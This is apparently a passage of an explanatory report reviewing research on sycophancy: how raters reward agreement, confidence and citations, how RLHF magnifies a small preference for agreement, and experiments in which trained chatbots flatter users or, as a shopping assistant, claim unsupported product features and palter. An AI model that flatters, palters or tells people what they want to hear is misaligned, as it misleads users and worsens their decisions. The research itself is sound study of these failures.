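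Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the proportion of notes left unresolved, and therefore withheld, depends on the threshold and penalties that X sets in the formula. A lower threshold would let through more correct political notes, but also more one-sided ones. They suggest using professional fact-checkers alongside the crowd, particularly during elections. DiResta agrees, and would keep Community Notes for the many subjects on which they work well. Using professionals would bring back the problem of perceived bias, but they could have checked the Los Angeles count against the county's records without waiting for both parties to accept the result.

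## What people reward when they rate AI answers

People who compare two chatbot answers usually can't see how others voted, so herding is less of a worry than on Reddit. To find out what these raters respond to, researchers label thousands of answers for features such as length, tone and agreement with the user, then test which features the winning answers tend to share.

### Agreement with the user

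Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed what predicted people's choices in HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. Other things being equal, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. They also tended to prefer truthful answers, and the two preferences conflicted only when the user was wrong.

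This kind of analysis has trouble separating flattery from deserved agreement. If users are right about most things, answers that agree with them will often be better. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore uses a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. It covers the HH-RLHF and Community Alignment datasets and votes from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Winning answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

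Given the newer result, people seem to reward flattery only on some subjects and with some methods of collecting ratings, and usually by a small margin. Even a small margin can matter if training magnifies it.

A confident tone also affects ratings, even when people are looking for mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones, and compared the errors crowdworkers reported with their own error annotations. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed them more often in the assertive answers. An assertive answer can therefore win partly because raters are less likely to notice its errors.

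These researchers all started with features they already suspected mattered. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead found features automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into separate features that people can interpret. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the preference signal. In an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten concepts captured much of the signal in six datasets. One such concept was an answer having several paragraphs under headings.

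Movva and colleagues also used the method to show that Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, a preference that most developers wouldn't want to train on. Some refusals deserve to lose because they are overcautious, but the vote alone doesn't show whether the model refused a harmless question or a dangerous one.

### Leaderboards and their corrections for style

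Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, giving each AI model a strength. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (style effect × style difference).

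The style difference for length is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. A similar formula applies to headings, lists and bold text.

Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If the fit attributes 0.24 of that to longer answers, the remaining 0.17 means the model would win about 54% of the time if both models' answers were equally long.

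After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered far more than formatting, even when the site later added tone and emoji to the statistical model. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.24 for answer length and 0.03 for headings.

Tone also had a clear effect on votes. For *Sentiment Control*, Arena used an AI model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost narrowly to very negative answers, probably because some users ask a chatbot for insults and enjoy getting them. Controlling for tone and emoji as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and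 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, which has a calmer tone.

Other leaderboards now make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one that occasionally interrupts ordinary chats to ask users to compare answers. The leaderboard adjusts for length, formatting and how long the answer took to load.

These adjustments can remove too much. Explaining each step of a calculation makes an answer longer and often better, so a correction for length may take away credit the model deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to measure the effect of length properly. The adjustments also miss any feature that nobody thought to measure, so a short, neutral answer that is persuasive but wrong keeps its votes.

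### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations should help people judge an answer, because they make it possible to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether voters pay attention to what the citations contain. They ran a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web and, over seven weeks, collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries.

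Answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had an AI model split each answer into separate claims, read the page cited for each one, and decide whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. In a Bradley-Terry model, a one-unit increase on the researchers' scale would raise an even chance of winning to about 57% in either case. Voters evidently didn't distinguish much between supporting and irrelevant citations.

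Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Users also favoured answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. This may not reflect poor judgment, because the researchers read some of the losing answers and found that they cited encyclopedia articles that were too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events.

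The votes weren't random, since three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance. But thorough answers tend to have more citations, both relevant and irrelevant, so we can't conclude from the correlation between irrelevant citations and votes alone that irrelevant citations attract votes.

In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some chosen at random. Citations increased trust even when they were random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes a randomised experiment on a representative US sample, in which links and citations raised trust even when they were incorrect or invented.

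In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who opened the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad sources, or people who were already suspicious may have been the ones who checked. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked participants directly which of two answers was more trustworthy, and their choices didn't always match the answers' objective quality.

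### Raters who contradict themselves

All this assumes that raters have a preference to report. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later.

The researchers looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a collection of ratings of AI answers. They found 44 cases in which one person had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater saw a chatbot return a simple hello three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. They judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the exchange contained nothing to have a stable opinion about, and that in another 14 the rater could reasonably have used more than one standard. For instance, a neutral reply about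 whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a request to an AI model is. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

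In PluriHarms these errors skewed toward lower harm scores, so adding more raters wouldn't cancel them out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. For example, suppose ten people vote six to four that a request is harmless. If four of the six are inconsistent and a developer drops them, the remaining vote is four to two that it is harmful.

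The study had no ground truth for harm, so it can't show that the new verdicts are right. The link between consistency and severity may also come partly from the scale, because someone who gives nearly every request a score close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. And dropping any large group of raters would change some close votes by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models.

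They also accept that many comparisons are easier than this. Choosing between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably draws on a stable preference. Their warning applies mainly to judgments about values, such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or appropriate.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorse what a user has done. On general advice questions, human replies endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. The models also endorsed 51% of actions in Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

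The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how people respond to such advice. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted it, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot to either validate or disapprove of the person's actions.

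After the live chats, people who had talked to the validating chatbot rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other group rated theirs. They also rated its competence 0.43 points higher, its integrity 0.45 points higher, and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. That last difference is also reported in the paper as 13%, meaning 13% of the other group's average rating, not 13 more people in every hundred who would come back.

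People who used the validating chatbot also believed more strongly that they had been in the right, by 1.03 points, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points. Participants often described the validating models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, people rated a reply more highly when told that a human had written it, but it affected their judgment equally whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

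No one independently judged who was right in the live chats, so some of the validation may have been deserved. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem to the extent that Reddit's verdicts are sound, and they produced larger effects on people's belief that they were in the right. A more serious limitation is that Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. We therefore can't tell from their results how much people were rewarding praise or punishing criticism.

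In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed the user's views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When participants were asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33% it would have received in an even split. People who chose it said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

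In a related experiment with 391 people, the affirming chatbot scored well above the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but not significantly higher for useful information. So people can tell these qualities apart when they rate each one separately, which a single vote doesn't let them do.

### Thirty decisions with a more agreeable chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions, chosen at random from 30 that economists commonly study, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after chatting to an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

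Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was already leaning, compared with 77% for the more agreeable version. The researchers also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found that the ordinary chatbot was, if anything, slightly more sycophantic than most. All of those models raised more supporting than opposing considerations, and sycophancy had shown no upward trend since 2024.

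Participants rated the more agreeable version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this difference could easily be due to chance. These effects are tiny. The difference in rated usefulness between an older and a newer OpenAI model was nearly three times as large.

The advice also moderated people's choices. Without a chatbot, the final decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 experts had predicted that the gap would widen. The more agreeable version barely changed the gap. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

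Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and correct for it, but still absorb the facts and objections it mentions. In support of this, people who used AI at least once a week moderated their choices more than others did. The more agreeable version of the chatbot flattered people more than they were used to and mentioned fewer facts.

### Why the experiments disagree

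Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conflicts with other people | Personal dilemmas | 30 economic and social decisions |
| Chatbots compared | Validating or disapproving | Affirming, neutral or challenging | Very agreeable or ordinarily agreeable |
| What people preferred | Validating | Affirming | Ordinarily agreeable, by a little |

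People might prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that criticises them, but still find one that always agrees a bit useless. Approval would then rise with agreement up to a point and level off or fall after that. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret their results this way, and think companies may already have set their models close to the level of agreement users like best.

The subject probably matters too. Someone deciding how to split an investment mainly wants information, while someone describing a fight with a sister may want comfort. In many of the 30 tasks, a good decision earned more money. Some tasks involved moral choices and showed the same moderating effect, but deciding whether to give a stranger part of three dollars is unlikely to threaten anyone's view of themselves. Testing the same chatbots on both decision tasks and personal conflicts would show whether the subject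 or the comparison matters more.

The findings about judgment conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues had no group that went without AI, so their results show only that people were more stubborn after using a validating chatbot than after using a disapproving one. Disapproval may have made people reconsider. In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, those who used an affirming chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used a neutral one. The outcomes weren't identical to those in Cheng and colleagues' study, but this suggests that disapproval accounts for part of the effect they found.

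Cheng and colleagues' comparison may be the more relevant one for preference data. If one answer tells users they were wrong and the other tells them they were right, the rater faces much the same choice as the participants in those experiments. If both answers are agreeable, as most chatbot answers seem to be, extra flattery may win few or no votes.

### Party loyalty and political lean

People on X rate notes partly by political side, and raters could do the same with AI answers about politics. Asking them which answer is less biased may not prevent this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A rater trying to reward the fairer answer may therefore choose the one that fits their own views.

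Suppose 60% of raters are Democrats and 40% are Republicans, and each rater picks the answer closer to their own party 70% of the time. The Democratic-leaning answer wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54% of the votes. A reward model trained on these votes would score such answers 0.16 higher, even if neither side's answers were more accurate. The gap would disappear if there were equal numbers of raters from each party.

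Screening out unreliable raters wouldn't correct this, because a loyal partisan can still rate consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found that ideology, like demographic and psychological traits, explained little or none of the variation in how consistent raters were.

A reward model can also lean politically when its training data contain no partisan votes. Fulay and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on datasets meant to teach them to tell true statements from false ones. They had the models score pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, and the models tended to score the left-leaning ones higher. Publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences leaned the same way, and larger models leaned further.

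Many of the paired statements expressed opinions, so scoring one of them higher isn't a factual error. The lean might come from the text the underlying language models learned from, from the true statements the datasets happened to include, or from a real difference in how well each side's typical claims fit the facts. Testing the same reward models on political claims with known answers, half awkward for the left and half for the right, would show whether the lean makes them less accurate.

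## How training magnifies a small preference for agreement

Raters often have only a slight preference for agreement, but Shapira and colleagues prove that training can turn it into a much larger change in a chatbot's behaviour. They trace the preference from raters' comparisons into the reward model, and from there into the chatbot.

### How rewards change the mix of answers

If a training algorithm struck the best possible balance between reward and the penalty for drift, the chatbot's new behaviour would follow an exact formula. For each possible answer to a prompt,

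new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z,

where β is the optimisation pressure and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training in effect multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, exp(β × reward).

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. The user is wrong. Before preference training, 30% of the model's answers agree with the user and 70% correct the mistake. Raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correction prefer the agreeing one 62% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward about 0.5 higher. Only the difference matters, so we can set the reward at 0.5 for agreeing answers and 0 for corrections. (Shapira and colleagues used this question in their tests, but the percentages are invented.)

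At β = 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of exp(0.5), or 1.65, and a correction has a weight of 1. The agreeing share is therefore (0.3 × 1.65) / (0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7 × 1), or 41%. At β = 4, the agreeing answer's weight is exp(2), or 7.39, and the agreeing share is 76%.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Weight of an agreeing answer | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
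| 2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 8 | 54.6 | 96% |

In every row, the raters choose the correction 38% of the time, but at β = 8 the chatbot gives it only 4% of the time.

The increase also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. If only 1% of its answers had agreed with the user, a β of 4 would raise that to 7%. Training has little to magnify when a model has learned the facts well enough to give nearly the same verdict whatever the user believes.

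Real answers also differ in quality, so the agreeing ones don't all have the same reward. Let p be the share of answers that agree before training, wA the average weight of agreeing answers and wC the average weight of corrections. Then

new share = p × wA / (p × wA + (1 − p) × wC).

Agreement with the user's false belief rises exactly when wA is greater than wC. Under weak pressure, when β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so comparing the average rewards is enough to tell whether agreement will rise. Shapira and colleagues call a higher average reward for agreeing answers a positive reward tilt. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can make up most of the average weight, so agreement may fall even if the tilt is positive.

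### Picking the best of several answers

Showing users only the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. If the reward depends only on agreement, users see an agreeing answer whenever the batch contains one. With four answers, the chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, the same as training at β = 4.

This method uses only the order of the rewards, so a lead of 0.01 would give the same 76% as a lead of 0.5. In practice, other features also affect the reward, which makes a small lead matter less. If rewards within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and agreement still adds 0.5, the best of four answers agrees with the user about 41% of the time. This variation would not change the training results in the table, because it multiplies the average weights of both groups by the same factor.

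Shapira and colleagues also derive an exact formula for choosing the best of N answers. This selection multiplies an answer's probability by N × u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher. When N is 4, an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely as before, and one that beats 90% of the others becomes almost three times as likely. Agreement rises if agreeing answers are concentrated near the top of the ranking.

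### From comparisons to reward tilt

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the agreeing answer's chance of being preferred into log-odds, then average over all the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices and there is enough data, this average equals the reward tilt.

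Agreeing answers can win most of these comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because log-odds give lopsided results extra influence. Suppose nine in ten of a model's corrections are clumsy, and each loses to an agreeing answer 60% of the time. The tenth is so clear that it wins 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. Their 60% chance of beating a clumsy correction has log-odds of 0.41, and their 1% chance of beating a clear one has log-odds of −4.60, so the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09. Training at β = 1 would cut the agreeing share from 30% to about 4%, because the model would mostly give clear corrections.

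Now suppose that the corrections are all alike and the agreeing answers vary. Nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. The overall win rate is again 54% and the tilt is again −0.09, but training at β = 1 raises the agreeing share to 37%. The fawning answers almost disappear, but the smoother agreeing answers gain more than the fawning ones lose. The agreeing share falls, as the negative tilt predicts, only when β is below about 0.1. A developer who knew only the win rate, or only the tilt, couldn't tell these two cases apart.

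The Bradley-Terry model may also fit badly, because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also prove a limit on how far a poor fit can lower the tilt. If all the chances of winning lie between 20% and 80%, and the reward model misjudges them by five percentage points on average, the tilt is at most 0.31 below the average log-odds. The 62% preference in the worked example has log-odds of 0.49, so the tilt would still be at least 0.18.

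When raters prefer agreement, the answer they favour depends on what the user believes. They could favour an answer that supports a tax cut or one that opposes it, depending on the user's view. This differs from a lean towards one side of the debate, and balancing the training data between the two sides would not remove this bias.

### A penalty that cancels the increase

The obvious remedy is to lower the reward of answers that agree with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest reduction that stops training from increasing agreement. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward multiplies each agreeing answer's weight by exp(−βλ). The share of agreeing answers stays where it was if the two average weights are then equal:

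exp(−βλ) × wA = wC, so λ = (1/β) × ln(wA/wC).

If wA is no greater than wC, the penalty is zero. The penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but does not remove what was already there. In the worked example, wA is exp(0.5β) and wC is 1, so the penalty is 0.5 at every level of pressure. This cancels the reward gap, and 30% of the answers still agree with the user after training.

This method keeps the chatbot closer to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, measured by KL divergence, than any other way of preventing the increase. It subtracts the same amount from the reward for every agreeing answer, so the chatbot can still learn to prefer a clear correction to a muddled one.

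The formula gives a separate penalty for each prompt, which would take too much computation for a large training set and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It holds agreement steady on average but not on every prompt. With a penalty of 0.5, a prompt with a reward gap of 1 would still have a gap of 0.5, and a β of 4 would raise agreement on that prompt from 30% to 76%.

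Developers would also need to know when a user is wrong, since penalising all agreement would teach the chatbot to contradict people who are right. They would need a reliable detector of agreement too, and a chatbot trained to score well could learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty would reduce helpfulness. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), imprecise grading limited the effect of a sycophancy penalty.

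### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions from factual tests such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added a hint of what the user believed. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, while in others the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, each trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128.

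On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user's error had a higher average reward than those that corrected it. Reward models with no tendency either way would have produced a figure of about 50%, so these models favoured the correction more often than not. The figure was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for all three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

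The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts how often the highest-scoring answers agree with the user. They divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and had a different chatbot answer them, without telling it to agree with the user or correct them. As they picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Some match was likely, because the same reward model had measured the tilt and scored the new answers. But the tilt had been measured on a different set of answers, so it wasn't just a quirk of that set.

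A version of this second chatbot trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF. That comparison involves one pair of models and can't show that reward tilt caused the difference.

The main weakness of the 30–40% estimate is that it relies on answers a model wrote under instruction. For the agreeing answers, the researchers told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which may have made those answers sound more confident or encouraging. They did not control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have been responding partly to style. Some questions were also poor tests of truth, such as one that asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue.

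*From Preference Data to Personalization* provides evidence from actual training, though with an AI judge instead of human raters. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. An AI model wrote a grading rubric for each value and another for its opposite. The prompt for the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained copies of a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric.

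After ten training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. The gap was 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The theorems predict this kind of growth when a reward favours agreement and training continues. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions.

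### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. Raters may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user, even if they think the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches their own belief. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they always share the belief in the prompt. The researchers therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that this setup produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than using separate raters.

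An invented example shows how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose raters who share a mistaken belief prefer the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other raters do so 35% of the time. If the people who wrote the prompts do the rating, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons, and training at β = 1 raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 63%. If strangers do the rating and 30% of them share the belief, the agreeing answer wins only 48.5% of comparisons, and the share falls slightly to 29%. But if raters mainly reward kindness, using strangers would make much less difference.

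Existing datasets give mixed evidence for the conjecture. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined user claims about morals or relationships that its grader judged invalid. It calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, which fits the conjecture. But it was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers also played the part of the user, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. These datasets also differ in their raters, questions and instructions. A proper test would give the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, then train a reward model on each group's choices.

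### Sycophancy from other stages of training

The theorems explain how preference training changes a model's tendency to agree, but not where it comes from. In the worked example, 30% of the answers agreed with the user before any rater was involved. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, with one test each for giving in to pushback, echoing opinions and flattery in personal advice. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every comparison, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92% of its score afterwards.

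This is consistent with the theorems, which allow preference training to push in either direction, but it suggests that the mechanism explains only a small part of the total in these models. Yang and colleagues note, however, that many of the example conversations used in the earlier stage were written by more advanced chatbots that had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy could therefore have come indirectly from preference training.

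Preference training can also increase sycophancy even when the preferred answers in the data agree with users no more than the rejected ones do. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that direct preference optimisation raised the rate at which the model OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer after the user objected from 12% to 32%. Yet in training pairs where only one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

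Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to pairs in which a large model had written the winning answer and a small one the losing answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the winners and losers produced a rate of 0.6%. Training had apparently taught OLMo 3 to resemble the large model in ways that no single pair revealed. Shapira and colleagues trace reward tilt to comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers to the same prompt, but only 4% of the OLMo 3 data were conversations with more than one turn, and no example showed a model giving in to a mistaken objection. Checking such data for a preference for agreement would therefore have missed the problem.

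Yang and colleagues found that the same stage raised OLMo 3's score on their pushback test by only 3.3 points. Their test used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model already gave in 60.5% of the time before that stage, so the two tests' results are hard to compare.

Some kinds of sycophancy appear earlier in training than others. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Models fresh from their initial training on text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they generally gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. But when a user objected to an answer they had already given, without offering a reason, they mostly kept it. Every version with further training gave in to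 these objections more often than the model it started from. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest after training on example conversations and fell with preference training, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

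## Training experiments that measured approval and truth separately

If training magnifies whatever raters like, a model could get higher ratings while becoming less truthful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine Bullshit* with a shopping assistant whose claims they could check against a product list.

### A shopping assistant trained to please

In each scenario, the assistant had details of three products, such as televisions. A customer who could see only the prices asked which of them had a particular feature. The researchers focused on the cheapest product because the customer would most like to hear that it had the feature. They wrote 3,600 scenarios. In a third of them, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature. In another third, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest it didn't include this detail.

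They then compared two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Training made the assistant slightly more accurate when the truth was welcome and far less accurate when it wasn't. With the three situations equally common, the assistant had information to support 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. An assistant that always said yes would have had support for 33% of them.

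The researchers also asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about each product and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, though they acknowledge that this is only a rough measure. After RLHF, the model's claims to customers followed these beliefs much less closely, so it had not simply lost track of the facts. The researchers measured the change with a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The index is 1 minus the size of the correlation between belief and claim, and it rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1.

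Meanwhile, the share of answers with the top rating of 5 rose by 48%, to more than 80%. The trained models came from an earlier project by the same group. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied the training feedback instead of people, by playing the customer and choosing between pairs of conversations.

### Four kinds of misleading language

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric sounds persuasive but has no substance, and weasel words are vague qualifiers used to avoid a firm statement. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, and unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence. All four became more common after RLHF, in the shopping task and in two other sets of prompts.

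| Increase after RLHF | Shopping | Advice in 100 assistant roles | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

These figures are probably percentage points, because a relative rise of 56% in unverified claims would be hard to reconcile with the fourfold rise in positive claims about unspecified features.

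In one example of paltering, a customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant recommended a $302 model that had one. After RLHF, it recommended a $268 model that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the product details did not specify the filter.

Paltering also became the most harmful of the four. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest suitable product. Other things being equal, paltering lowered this score by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after it. Empty rhetoric and weasel words did no measurable harm to purchases after training, so a rise in those two may matter less than it appears to in the table.

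The AI model o3-mini labeled which answers contained each kind of language. To check its labels, the researchers asked 1,200 people to judge answers from 30 scenarios, with ten people for each answer and category. The people barely agreed with one another: on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The model matched the majority 90% of the time on unverified claims but only 70% on paltering and empty rhetoric. With 30 scenarios, the true rate for those two categories could easily be anywhere from 52% to 83%.

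The judge matched people whenever at least 80% of them agreed. In a second study, 300 people endorsed about 90% of its verdicts, but they had read its reasoning first, which probably swayed them.

Critics could also object to the definitions. The judge's instructions list "might" and "could" as examples of weasel words, but an honest answer about an unspecified feature may need those words. A judge has to decide that an omission was meant to mislead before calling it paltering. The figures for false claims about products are more reliable because they are based on the product list, although an AI model still had to determine what each answer claimed.

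### The same training with better-informed ratings

In the *RLHS* experiments, training an assistant on simulated customers' immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the value of the purchases fell below zero. When the customers learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the conversation, training raised both satisfaction and value, and made the assistant more truthful.

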